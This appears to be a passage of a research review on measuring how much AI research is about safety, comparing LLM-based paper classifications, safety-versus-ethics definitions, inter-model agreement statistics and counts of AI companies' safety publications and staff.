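A cheap first reading, the screen, sorts every paper into a class. Silva and Oduro tuned it for recall by instructing the model to choose ethics or safety whenever it was unsure. Medical researchers also favor recall when they search thousands of abstracts for studies to include in a review, because missing a study is usually worse than including an irrelevant one that someone can discard later, and the resulting list is usually long. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* compared 515 prompts and found an average recall of 84 percent with a precision of only 18 percent. *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening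 in systematic reviews* also reports that models found the relevant studies but included many irrelevant ones.

The screen kept 3,172 safety papers and 5,202 ethics papers. A second DeepSeek model read these using a prompt of about 4,100 words and worked examples of difficult cases. It scored how central the safety or ethics concern was to each paper: 1 for a side note, 2 for a goal as important as any other, and 3 for the main goal. Silva and Oduro call this the **motivation gate**. The study dropped papers that scored 1 and counted those that scored 2 or 3 as "confirmed". This two-step procedure cost about 81 percent less than using the long prompt on every paper.

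The gate can discard a paper from the safety class, but it can't recover one that the screen missed or move a paper from ethics to safety. It removed nearly a third of the safety papers and left 2,182.

Confirmed safety papers rose from 34 (0.5 percent of accepted papers) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4 percent) in 2025. Silva and Oduro concluded that the generous screen had not created this growth, because the confirmed share was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points below the screened share in every year.

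That supports the increase in percentage points, but not the growth rate. If the gap was 1.5 points in both 2020 and 2025, the screened share rose roughly fourfold, from about 2 to 7.9 percent, while the confirmed share rose thirteenfold. For the same change in funding, the elasticity of the safety share would therefore be nearly twice as large for the confirmed papers as for the screened papers.

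### Checking one model against another

To test the labels, Silva and Oduro ran the same prompts on Gemma 4 26B A4B, a model from a different family, using samples weighted to represent the whole corpus. Gemma and DeepSeek agreed 98 percent of the time on whether the screen should keep or drop a paper, with a kappa of 0.89. They agreed 85 percent of the time on the motivation gate, but with a kappa of only 0.46.

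Kappa fell so far because most papers pass the gate. DeepSeek passed about 77 percent of them, and the published figures imply that Gemma passed about 91 percent. At those rates, two models choosing at random would both pass 70 percent of papers and both reject 2 percent, so chance alone would produce 72 percent agreement:

kappa = (0.85 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72) ≈ 0.46

If each model had passed half the papers, the same 85 percent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70. Silva and Oduro therefore also report Gwet's AC1, which calculates chance agreement from the average of the two pass rates, here 84 percent. Chance agreement is then 2 × 0.84 × 0.16, or 27 percent, and AC1 is 0.79.

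The pass rates imply that in nearly all the disputed cases, DeepSeek rejected a paper that Gemma would have kept. If Gemma had done the second reading, the study would have confirmed roughly 18 percent more papers across safety and ethics. Silva and Oduro report that safety overtook ethics in 2025, by 1,282 papers to 1,213, but a lead that small could depend on which model did the second reading. Safety's lead at the machine learning and language conferences alone, 1,255 to 836, is more secure.

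One of the two researchers then judged every disagreement on a label that mattered for the findings, using the title, the abstract and the definitions in the prompt. There were 131 disputed labels on 124 papers:

| Disputed label | Cases | Human sided with DeepSeek | Human sided with Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen: keep or drop | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| Motivation gate | 34 | 29 | 5 |
| Mentions social harm | 32 | 25 | 7 |
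| Focuses on race | 12 | 11 | 1 |
| Names Black communities | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Describes racial harm as safety or ethics | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| All | 131 | 96 | 35 |

Overall, the human sided with DeepSeek in 73 percent of cases, but DeepSeek did poorly on the screen, where the human sided with Gemma in 18 of 30. In all 18, DeepSeek had kept a paper that the human would have dropped. Some of these papers, for example, used "bias" in its statistical sense, and others dealt with the security of narrow models. A screen tuned for recall should make this kind of mistake, because the gate exists to remove such papers. It is therefore reassuring that the human supported DeepSeek's stricter judgements at the gate.

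Silva and Oduro don't make clear whether the person doing this check could see the models' labels. Nobody examined papers on which both models agreed, so mistakes the models shared would have gone unnoticed. Relevant papers that the screen discarded are especially hard to detect. The sample contained 200 discarded papers, each standing for about 300 others. If three in every thousand discarded papers were relevant, the study would be missing about 180 papers, but the sample could easily have contained none of them.

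ETO could report precision and recall because its staff had labelled a validation set. Agreement between two models can't replace those labels, since models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes about what counts as safety.

### What the two counts have in common

Both counts show a jump between 2023 and 2024. Safety's share went from 1.5 to 4.2 percent in the Tracker and from 1.5 to 4.0 percent in Silva and Oduro's study. They also find similar topics:

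| Main topic | Tracker | Silva and Oduro |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 761 |
| Alignment training | 457 | 398 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 127 |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 422 |
| Safeguards | 199 | 124 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising work that people struggle to check) | 164 | 113 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 11 |
| Monitoring | 53 | 18 |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | 19 |
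| Scheming and deception | 34 | 14 |
| Agent foundations (theory of how rational agents behave) | 27 | 37 |
| Policy and governance | 26 | 21 |
| Control | 9 | 2 |
| Strategy and forecasting | 8 | 6 |
| Model organisms (models made to misbehave for study) | 5 | 3 |
| Biorisk | 3 | 1 |
| AI welfare | 2 | 1 |
| Harm and trustworthiness evaluations | – | 91 |
| Auditing and third-party evaluation | – | 13 |
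| Total | 2,328 | 2,182 |

Interpretability, alignment training and red-teaming make up 60 percent of the Tracker's safety papers and 72 percent of Silva and Oduro's. Alignment training teaches a model to behave as people intend, and red-teaming means attacking it to expose weaknesses. The Tracker has nine papers on control, which tries to prevent harm even from a model that is trying to cause it, and three on biorisk. Silva and Oduro have two on control and one on biorisk.

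Those tiny numbers partly reflect the method. Each paper counts under one main topic, so a red-teaming study of biological weapons could be counted under red-teaming rather than biorisk. The Tracker also warns that research on control may appear mostly outside conference proceedings. Silva and Oduro count only 28 papers, or 1.3 percent, on control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biorisk, and contrast this with the field's public case for safety research, in which catastrophic risk is central. The same four topics account for 4.3 percent of the Tracker's papers.

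The agreement between the counts is weaker evidence than it looks. Papers from the Tracker's three conferences make up 59 percent of Silva and Oduro's corpus. Both projects used DeepSeek models and nearly the same four classes, and all 17 of the Tracker's topics are among Silva and Oduro's 19. An error in this shared approach would appear in both results.

The shared approach could also help explain the jump. Silva and Oduro's rules count work on fooling image classifiers as reliability and work on tricking chatbots as safety, so a researcher who switched from the first to the second moved into the safety class, even if the methods changed little. As language models spread, the safety class would have grown even if researchers' concern about catastrophe had not changed. Yearly figures for the reliability class would help show how much of the growth came from researchers switching in this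 way.

The counts differ for the early years. Adversarial robustness was the Tracker's largest topic from 2020 to 2022, while Silva and Oduro put 56 percent of 2020's safety papers under interpretability and related work. Each found only a few dozen safety papers that year, so classifying a handful of borderline papers differently could change which topic ranked first. Agent foundations fell from 17.6 percent of Silva and Oduro's safety papers in 2020 to 0.6 percent in 2025 because the rest of the field grew from a small base. The number of agent foundations papers barely changed, at about six in 2020 and eight in 2025.

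### What abstracts leave out

Authors choose what to emphasise in an abstract, so the motivation gate can measure only stated motivation. A researcher who adds a sentence about safe AI to an otherwise unchanged paper may move it from 1 to 2 on the scale and into the safety count. Economists would call this **relabelling**, which means describing the same work in new words because the new description brings rewards. Researchers could respond to a new grant programme by changing their abstracts before they change their research, and a classifier that reads only abstracts would count both changes as growth in safety research.

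The opposite error is to miss relevant work that appears only in the body of a paper. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that they miss some discussions of race this way, and plan to relabel some papers from their full texts. Full texts might help. In *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026), a model ranked 100 papers by quality, and its correlation with human reviewers was 0.04 to 0.10 higher when it had the whole paper than when it had only the abstract. Topic is easier to recognise than quality, so the gain for safety labels might be smaller. More text doesn't always help. In the comparison of 515 medical screening prompts, models did slightly worse with abstracts than with titles.

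### Whose harm counts as safety

Silva and Oduro use the narrow definition to criticise it. They chose it because it governs which risks trigger action in AI companies' safety policies. Most of those policies set thresholds for cyberattacks, loss of control and help with weapons, but none for racial discrimination. NVIDIA and Cohere are partial exceptions.

Silva and Oduro draw on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who holds that modern Western thought treats one kind of person, the white bourgeois man, as if he stood for all humanity. They think people in AI safety repeat this when they class some harms as catastrophes and harm to Black people as mere bias. Anti-Black racism has been catastrophic by any reasonable measure, in their view, so the distinction depends on who suffers. Physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, has defended prioritizing extinction risk by saying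 that other problems cease to matter once everyone is dead. Silva and Oduro reply that what counts as a catastrophe depends on who defines it.

Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mention race and none name Black communities. About 11 percent mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 percent of ethics papers. Among 254 papers that focus on race, only three describe racial harm in safety terms. This pattern holds even when a safety measure causes the harm. For instance, several studies found that filters for toxic language work badly for speakers of African American English, and described this as an ethics problem.

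One objection is that the definition produces the result, because the prompt classifies most work on social bias as ethics rather than safety. Silva and Oduro partly accept this and say they rely on three measures that don't depend on the class label. But one of these, how often safety papers mention race, does depend on the label, because the same rule keeps many papers about race out of the safety class. The comparison of 11 and 78 percent has a similar weakness, because their rules don't count catastrophic risk alone as social harm. A paper on preventing a deadly engineered pandemic might therefore not count as mentioning harm to people.

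The other two measures are stronger because the model recorded the vocabulary for racial harm separately from the class, and the place of publication doesn't depend on the prompt. The three ethics venues publish 2.5 percent of the corpus but 55 percent of the papers that focus on race.

These findings show that researchers treat racial harm and AI safety as separate subjects. Whether they should depends on values, so a classifier can't settle it. A funder trying to prevent loss of control has good reason to count that work separately, however serious it considers racism. But the resulting figure shouldn't be presented as the share of research that protects people from AI.

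Ethics stayed between 5 and 7 percent of accepted papers while safety grew. Counting the two together would give a share of 5.1 percent in 2020 and 12.4 percent in 2025, a 2.4-fold increase instead of the 13-fold increase for safety alone. Silva and Oduro don't propose simply merging the two, and they warn against using their results to absorb research on race into safety on safety's existing terms. They want the evaluation and regulation of AI to become accountable to Black communities.

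## The same papers under two definitions

Silva and Oduro deliberately chose a narrow definition of safety. To see how much that choice mattered, they compared their labels with those of Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, who had sorted many of the same papers under a broader definition. Published estimates of safety's share of research usually differ in both the definition they use and the papers they cover, so it is hard to tell what caused a gap between them. Here the papers are the same, so any disagreement comes from the definitions or from how each pair of researchers applied them.

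### Roytburg and Miller's labels

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* examines whether safety and ethics researchers write papers together, so Roytburg and Miller had to decide which papers belonged to each field. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. The set included workshop papers and demos, but not the 2025 papers from NeurIPS or ICML.

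They searched titles and abstracts for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords drawn from surveys of the two fields. Some of the safety terms, such as "reward hacking" and "existential risk", rarely appear outside safety research, but others, such as "out-of-distribution", "testing" and "validation", are common throughout machine learning. They kept every paper with at least one match, which left 11,831.

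Roytburg and Miller tested the keywords on 75 safety papers, 75 ethics papers and 75 unrelated ones. Recall was 91 percent for safety and 80 percent for ethics, with false-positive rates of 41.3 and 56 percent. The recall figures are probably too high, because the safety and ethics papers came from the same surveys as the keywords. The false-positive rates also look too high. Only 13 percent of all NeurIPS papers matched any keyword, which would be impossible if 41 percent of ordinary papers matched a safety term. Perhaps many of the false positives were ethics papers containing safety words, or the reverse.

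Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then read the matching papers and kept the 6,442 whose main topic was safety or ethics. Its prompt defined safety as the technical work of making advanced AI systems robust, reliable and likely to behave as intended. Gemini rejected 65 percent of the matches from language-processing conferences but only 2 percent of those from ICLR.

Two people checked 120 of Gemini's decisions. Roytburg and Miller report a Cohen's kappa of 0.925 between the two checkers, but this seems to be the raw agreement rate, because the checkers agreed on 111 of the 120 decisions, which is exactly 0.925. If a little over half of the papers passed, as in the full set, kappa would be about 0.85, which is still high.

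Finally, Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by dividing the number of safety keywords it matched by the total number of keywords it matched. They called the 2,874 papers that scored 1 "pure safety" and the 2,959 that scored 0 "pure ethics". The other 609 scored in between. The score depends only on wording, so a paper on unfair hiring software would count as pure safety if the only keywords in its abstract were "interpretability" and "validation".

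### How 4,317 papers changed class

Silva and Oduro matched papers by title, conference and year, and found 4,317 of the 5,446 that Roytburg and Miller had labelled at conferences covered by both studies. Many of the rest are probably workshop papers and demos, which Silva and Oduro had left out. The comparison uses categories that Silva and Oduro attribute to Gemini, not the keyword score, and treats explainability as a separate category.

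| Roytburg and Miller's category | Papers | Silva and Oduro: ethics | Safety | Reliability | General machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 2,091 | 81.1% | 4.7% | 4.5% | 9.6% |
| Safety | 1,882 | 9.6% | 27.3% | 31.0% | 32.1% |
| Explainability | 344 | 18.3% | 19.2% | 44.5% | 18.0% |

The two studies agree on four-fifths of the ethics papers but on barely a quarter of the safety papers. Even a quarter is a high estimate, because the table uses the labels from Silva and Oduro's first reading, in which DeepSeek kept any doubtful paper. If the second reading removed these papers at its usual rate, fewer than a fifth of Roytburg and Miller's 1,882 safety papers would remain.

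The two studies mostly agree on how to separate safety from ethics. Roytburg and Miller classified about 2,490 papers as safety or ethics that Silva and Oduro also put in one of those two classes. Both studies chose the same class for 89 percent of these papers, with a kappa of about 0.71. They disagree mostly about where safety ends and the rest of machine learning begins. Agreement by venue is consistent with this, at 96.6 percent for FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability, and 37.3 percent for NeurIPS, a general machine learning conference.

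The dispute is partly about how to define safety. Roytburg and Miller include work on whether an image classifier can handle altered images, whether a model's stated uncertainty is accurate, and whether software can formally verify a system. Silva and Oduro classify such work as reliability unless it concerns highly capable systems, because they didn't want every gain in reliability to count as safety. This difference accounts for most of the 31.0 percent.

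Silva and Oduro attribute the 32.1 percent under general machine learning to words with more than one meaning. "Conservative" or "safe" reinforcement learning, for instance, may just mean that an algorithm avoids actions it has little data about. "Alignment" is ambiguous too. On this view, the broader count includes these papers by mistake, and no reasonable definition would include them.

That explanation probably goes too far. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", on which Roytburg and Miller based much of their definition, lists safe exploration and changes in a system's input data among its five problems. A paper on cautious reinforcement learning may well fit that agenda. Silva and Oduro don't report checking these papers by hand, so nobody knows how many of the roughly 600 are errors.

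They suggest that readers who prefer a broader definition count the reliability class as safety. Doing so raises agreement on Roytburg and Miller's safety papers from 27 percent to only 58 percent.

The broader definition also missed many papers that meet the narrower one. Silva and Oduro's first reading classed 3,172 papers as safety, but only about 680 of them appear among the matched papers. The missing 2025 conferences explain perhaps 700 of the other 2,500, and failed title matches explain some more. Roytburg and Miller's filters discarded the rest, which is at least several hundred papers and probably well over a thousand. Gaps in the keywords may be the reason. The list in their appendix includes "jailbreaking" but not "jailbreak", and "AI robustness" but not "robustness", although it shows only about 80 of the 114 safety terms.

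These labels also affect measures of collaboration between fields. Roytburg and Miller found that 83 percent of collaborations were between authors in the same field, and concluded that safety and ethics researchers are deeply divided. If about a third of their safety papers are ordinary machine learning, some of that division is between ethics and machine learning in general. They acknowledge that dividing the fields differently could change the numbers.

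### Drawing the line by institution

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, assigned papers to fields mostly by their source rather than their text. Their ethics papers are the complete proceedings of two conferences, FAccT and AIES, since 2018. No comparable conference exists for safety, so they took 383 papers from an earlier review and added 1,397 by individual researchers and 35 organisations, including Anthropic, DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They excluded papers that did not focus on safety or that concerned a single application, such as electricity grids. This left 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers.

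One of the two researchers read every title and abstract and assigned each paper up to three risks. The safety papers most often dealt with faulty specification or design, which includes overfitting, poor modelling choices and unreliable benchmarks. Silva and Oduro would probably have classed much of this work as reliability or general machine learning.

The researcher also labelled the papers a second time with a combined list of safety and ethics risks. Seven concerns turned up in both fields:

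- lack of interpretability
- misunderstanding what a system should do or can do
- unreliable benchmarks and results that others can't reproduce
- weak governance
- poor records of where data came from
- changes in the data a system encounters
- malicious use

Some risks appeared almost entirely in one field. Ethics papers covered people's inability to challenge automated decisions and the use of algorithms to manage workers, while safety papers covered outsiders who tamper with an agent's reward signal and agents that collude. Papers on concerns the two fields share are the most likely to change class when someone rewrites a definition. For example, Silva and Oduro spread Roytburg and Miller's 344 explainability papers across all four of their own classes.

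Identifying papers by their venue, organisation or funder is easy but misses many relevant ones. Silva and Oduro found that two-thirds of ethics papers appeared outside the specialist ethics conferences. The AI Safety Research Tracker could link only 150 of 954 safety papers from 2026 to a safety organisation or funder on its list. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept that their choice of organisations may have biased their sample.

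A definition that relies on a list of organisations would be a poor basis for an innovation elasticity. A grant to a listed organisation would increase the number of "safety" papers almost regardless of what its staff wrote about, as long as the papers passed a fairly loose check on topic. If the same grant programme led a university group to switch to safety research, the group's papers might not count at all.

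Their map also shows that the wording of safety and ethics abstracts has become more similar over the years, mainly because safety papers have moved towards the typical ethics paper. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may be making all abstracts sound alike. Whatever the cause, a classifier that separated the two fields well in 2020 may do worse on recent papers.

### Why the published shares differ

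ETO's *How we define AI safety* calls measurements of the field "inherently imprecise" because no objective definition exists. But much of the variation in published shares has more ordinary causes. The table compares these shares. The 2019–2024 figure comes from the country counts in ETO's *AI safety* and in its table for AI as a whole.

| Source | What counts as safety | Denominator | Unit | Years | Safety share |
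|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO, first edition | Broad: robustness, explainability, bias, alignment | AI articles worldwide, about 1.2 million | Scholarly articles with an English title or abstract | 2017–2022 | 2% (2.5% calculated) |
| ETO, second edition | Same | AI articles worldwide | Same | 2018–2023 | about 2% |
| ETO, current edition | Same | AI articles worldwide, about 1.84 million | Same | 2019–2024 | about 3% (calculated) |
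| ETO, reported by Semafor | Same | 172,621 AI papers by American authors | Research papers | 2017–2021 | 5% |
| Roytburg and Miller, pure safety | Broad: robustness, interpretability, alignment | All 102,329 papers from twelve conferences | Conference papers, including workshops | 2020–2025 | 2.8% (calculated) |
| Roytburg and Miller, pure safety | Same | Only the 6,442 safety and ethics papers | Same | 2020–2025 | 44.6% |
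| Tracker | Narrow: advanced systems and misalignment | 55,794 papers from three conferences | Accepted main-conference papers | 2019–2026 | 4.2% |
| Silva and Oduro, first reading | Narrow: misalignment, misuse, loss of control | 69,290 papers from ten conferences | Accepted main-conference papers | 2020–2025 | 4.6% |
| Silva and Oduro, confirmed | Same, and safety must be a main goal | Same | Same | 2020–2025 | 3.1% |

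Roytburg and Miller's two figures differ only because they have different denominators. ETO used the same definition for American authors as for the world, so the difference between 5 and 2 percent reflects who wrote the papers.

The Tracker's share is 4.2 percent and Silva and Oduro's is 3.1 percent because they cover different years. Over 2020 to 2025 alone, 1,320 of the Tracker's 41,114 papers are about safety, or 3.2 percent. ETO's broad definition gives a larger share than the Tracker's narrow one when the years match. For 2019 to 2024, the period of ETO's current edition, ETO's share is about 3 percent and the Tracker's is 1.9 percent. The Tracker's overall share is higher than ETO's because it includes 2025 and 2026, when safety's share was highest.

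That remaining gap combines two opposing effects, which can be roughly separated using Silva and Oduro's data. Their confirmed safety papers made up 1.8 percent of accepted papers from 2020 to 2024. ETO would also count most research on bias and fairness, which Silva and Oduro put under ethics. They report that fairness stayed near 40 percent of ethics papers, so adding it raises the safety share to about 4.4 percent. The share under ETO's definition is probably higher still, because that definition also covers robustness to noisy data and explanations of narrow models, for which Silva and Oduro give no totals.

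The definition therefore more than doubles the share at these conferences. Moving from the conferences to ETO's corpus lowers it from at least 4.4 percent to about 3 percent, presumably because ETO's corpus contains a lot of applied work in fields such as medicine and electricity supply. The conferences in Silva and Oduro's study include three devoted to ethics and society, which raises the 4.4 percent a little. ETO's classifier also makes errors, so these steps show only the direction and rough size of each effect.

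### Growth rates depend on the definition too

The choice of definition affects the measured growth rate only if the ratio between the broad and narrow counts changes over time. If a broad definition always counted twice as many papers as a narrow one, both would show the same growth rate, and an economist could use either to estimate an elasticity.

Silva and Oduro's yearly figures let us test the definitions on a single corpus. The table starts with their confirmed safety papers and narrows or broadens the definition. The row with fairness again includes an assumed 40 percent of each year's ethics papers.

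| What counts | 2020 | 2025 | Growth in share | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety without interpretability and monitoring | 0.2% | 4.3% | 20-fold | 4.1 |
| Safety | 0.5% | 6.4% | 13-fold | 5.9 |
| Safety and fairness | 2.3% | 8.8% | 3.8-fold | 6.5 |
| Safety and all ethics | 5.1% | 12.4% | 2.4-fold | 7.3 |

Estimates of growth vary more than estimates of the 2025 share. The largest growth factor is about eight times the smallest, compared with about three times for the share. The growth factor in the top row is very uncertain because it starts from only about 15 papers, but growth still varies more than the share when that row is excluded.

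The reason is that the ratio between the broad and narrow counts changed. Adding fairness multiplied the safety count by 4.7 in 2020 but by only 1.4 in 2025, because safety had grown much faster than fairness. Growth under the broader definition is then

13 × (1.4 / 4.7) ≈ 3.8

and the two definitions would agree on growth only if the ratio had stayed the same.

An elasticity has the same problem because it is calculated from the logarithm of the growth factor. If an economist attributed all the growth in each share to the same increase in funding, the elasticity for safety and ethics together would be about a third of the elasticity for safety alone, whatever the size of the increase.

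The change in percentage points depends less on the definition, ranging from 4.1 to 7.3. Most of the rise came from papers that all four definitions include, and the fairness and ethics papers added a fairly steady share. A funder could reasonably say that safety's share of papers at these conferences rose by about 4 to 7 points in five years. But this stability is specific to this case, because adding a class of papers that was growing or shrinking quickly, as the reliability class might be, would have altered the point change too.

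Growth estimates that start from a small number of papers can differ widely even when the definitions nearly match. Between 2020 and 2025, safety's share grew 8.6-fold in the Tracker, which had 26 safety papers in 2020, and 13-fold in Silva and Oduro's study, which had 34. Starting in 2023, when both had at least 100 safety papers, the share grew 4.0-fold and 4.3-fold.

The growth rate also depends on the years chosen. ETO's counts imply that safety's share of AI research grew by about 13 percent a year from 2017 to 2022. That is slower than the growth in the conference figures, but the period ends before the jump of 2024. From 2020 to 2022 the Tracker's share grew by about 16 percent a year, though this estimate depends on a few dozen papers.

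The field can also change while a definition's wording stays the same. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began largely as safety research and is now a standard way to make chatbots useful. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history of the field's research directions on the forum LessWrong, reports 25 arXiv papers on the method in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. Roytburg and Miller's keyword "human feedback" would pick up most of them in both years. A labeller who asked whether safety was a main goal might accept most of the early papers and few of the recent ones. Counting by keyword would therefore show about 70-fold growth in this line of safety research, while counting by the labeller's decisions could show very little.

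## Counting what AI companies publish

Many proposals for more safety research target the few companies that build the most capable models. Safety's share of papers at conferences or across the whole field doesn't show how those companies divide their work, so several people have counted the companies' own publications. There are few enough of these for one person to collect, but they include only what the companies choose to publish.

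### The January 2026 count

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* covers 59 posts on OpenAI's blog from 2016 to 2025, 86 on Anthropic's from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's publication index, which starts in 2023. One of Google's Gemini models estimated, from the title alone, the probability that each work was about safety, capabilities or something else. The author then rounded the safety probability to a yes or no, so a title rated 45 percent safety, 30 percent capabilities and 25 percent other would count as non-safety even though safety was its most likely topic.

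The author then fitted a trend to each company's labels. Safety's share of publications rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell at Anthropic. The fall was the biggest surprise, because people in AI safety generally think Anthropic devotes the most resources to it. The author concluded that this reputation comes mostly from what Anthropic published around 2023, and that someone judging only by current publications might rank Anthropic and OpenAI equally.

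The author also gave several reasons to doubt these trends. The companies' confidence intervals overlap or nearly do. OpenAI's 59 posts average about six a year, so changing the label on one post would move a typical year's share by 17 percentage points. The author considers the mismatched units the biggest fault, since a post on a company's front page differs from an entry in an index of papers, and OpenAI seems choosier than Anthropic about what it posts. Anthropic's share might also have fallen only because its product teams, such as the one behind the coding tool Claude Code, had started to publish more.

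One reader pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment site, which the program hadn't searched, and the author agreed to include them in a second version. Another noted that DeepMind does far more scientific work unrelated to language models than the other two companies. Companies publish that kind of work freely, so it lowers the safety share of DeepMind's publications whatever the company does with its main models.

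### Older and newer counts

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) had already looked for every paper on safe AI development that the same three companies published between January 2022 and July 2024. They went through the companies' websites by hand and searched arXiv for papers with safety terms in the title and a first author from one of the companies. Of the 80 papers they found, 31 were about better ways to train models on human feedback, 19 about interpretability, 10 about robustness and 9 about safety evaluations. Only one was about model organisms, and none dealt with multi-agent safety or with controlling AI systems that might be misaligned. They corrected the first version in September 2024 because an error in their code had excluded some relevant papers.

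Delaney and colleagues wanted to help outside funders avoid paying for work that companies would do anyway. They didn't need to count capability papers for that, so their study doesn't give the share of companies' research that is about safety.

The same is true of the newest count, in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). It includes papers that might plausibly help avert large-scale harm from misaligned or misused AI, and excludes capability research, model documentation and papers on hallucination (a model's tendency to produce false information). Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, collected the papers up to July 2025. The institute's staff added later papers and more companies.

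| Safety papers | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| 2024 | 11 | 11 | 12 | 5 |
| 2025 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 2026, to 31 May | 8 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 46 | 40 | 28 | 9 |

Alibaba had four, and xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral had none.

Anthropic's count of safety papers nearly tripled between 2023 and 2025, yet the January 2026 study found that safety's share of its posts was falling. DeepMind's count fell by almost a third while its share rose slightly. Both studies could be right if Anthropic's other publications grew faster than its safety papers and DeepMind's other publications shrank faster. But the studies also used different sources and definitions, so comparing them can't show whether this is the explanation.

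The institute uses these counts to help grade companies. A panel of seven experts grades them in six areas, including preparedness for extreme risks. The paper count is one of four indicators of preparedness, and each expert decides how much weight to give it. Anthropic, with 46 papers, and OpenAI, with 28, both received a D+ in this area. DeepMind received a D with 40 papers, and Meta received an F with nine, as did companies with none.

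*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) did include a denominator. They counted generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025, comparing Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with six American universities. They used an OpenAI model to help decide which papers were about safety or reliability. Their definition was broader than Delaney and colleagues', since it included research on policy and on harms that appear only once people use a product. Safety made up 16 percent of the companies' papers and 12 percent of the universities'.

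Those percentages credit each institution according to its share of a paper's authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half a paper for OpenAI. Without this adjustment, the safety share of the companies' generative AI papers could be either 15 or 18 percent. Strauss and colleagues list 383 safety papers and 2,157 generative AI papers for the companies, which gives 18 percent. But their company and university totals add up to 8,261, while they report 9,439 papers overall. The difference of 1,178 is exactly the total number of safety papers. Either the overall total counts safety papers twice, or the 2,157 excludes the companies' safety papers, in which case the share is 15 percent.

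Google DeepMind accounts for 63 percent of the companies' adjusted papers, so the average mostly describes one company. Strauss and colleagues also count citations, which gives more weight to influential work. Companies produced 30 percent of the papers but received 60 percent of the citations. A few papers can dominate a citation count, however. The dataset has no citations for an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions, although Strauss and colleagues say the paper has 13,000. Including them would raise OpenAI's citation total by about 73 percent.

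### The hidden denominator

No count of publications can include projects that a company keeps to itself. Imagine a company that publishes all its safety research but becomes more secretive about capabilities:

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Safety projects | 10 | 10 |
| Capability projects | 90 | 190 |
| Published safety projects | 10 | 10 |
| Published capability projects | 40 | 15 |
| Safety share of publications | 20% | 40% |
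| Safety share of all projects | 10% | 5% |

The published share doubles while the true share halves. The relation between them is easiest to see in the ratio of safety to capability projects:

published ratio = true ratio × (fraction of safety projects published / fraction of capability projects published)

At first the company publishes 44 percent of its capability projects, so the published ratio is 2.25 times the true one. Later it publishes 8 percent, and the published ratio is almost 13 times the true one.

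An elasticity calculated from these publications would have the wrong sign. If funding for safety research had doubled between the two dates, the elasticity would be about 1.4 for the published ratio but about −1.1 for the true ratio.

Estimating the safety share of a company's research from its publications requires knowing how much more likely the company is to publish a safety project than a capability project. If it is twice as likely, a published share of 20 percent means a true share of 11 percent. If it is ten times as likely, the true share is 2.4 percent.

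Outsiders don't know these publication rates but have reason to think the rates change. Strauss and colleagues found signs that published AI research declined broadly between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They mention reports that DeepMind may be holding back research for competitive reasons, and note its shift from pure research towards building the Gemini products.

Companies withhold safety research too. Delaney and colleagues point out that some of it also makes models more capable, so publishing it could help competitors. Details of safeguards could help attackers, and sometimes researchers don't want to spend time writing a paper. These reasons apply more to some topics than others. Interpretability research is fairly harmless to publish, while people could use some robustness research to get past a model's defences. The mix of safety topics in companies' publications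 may therefore be as misleading as the share of those publications that is about safety.

How much missing capability research distorts these counts depends partly on whether it is published late or never. The January 2026 count gives an expected delay of about six months for successful results. If that is right, a count for 2023 would be nearly complete by now, and only recent figures would mislead. If such results are rarely published at all, the safety share is too high for every year.

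Companies also limit what invited evaluators can reveal. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluation group METR saw internal evidence of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. But METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on it. A similar agreement could solve the denominator problem, because an evaluator could publish the number of safety and capability projects without describing any of them.

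### Staff and spending

Measuring the inputs to research, most obviously staff, avoids the problem of unpublished papers. Parmy Olson's March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson 2026), gives what it calls a rough estimate of safety staffing. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, about 373 of more than 11,000 employees (3.4 percent) at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI worked full-time on safety, including around 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. Mentat objects that the estimate doesn't define safety work.

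*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the field had 604 full-time technical safety researchers in 2025, including those at universities and non-profits. Four companies would employ about 60 percent of the field if both estimates used the same definition, but they probably don't, since safety staff can include people who run safeguards for existing products. The field estimate also isn't fully independent of publication counts, because it partly relies on companies' research agendas and papers to infer how many researchers some of them have.

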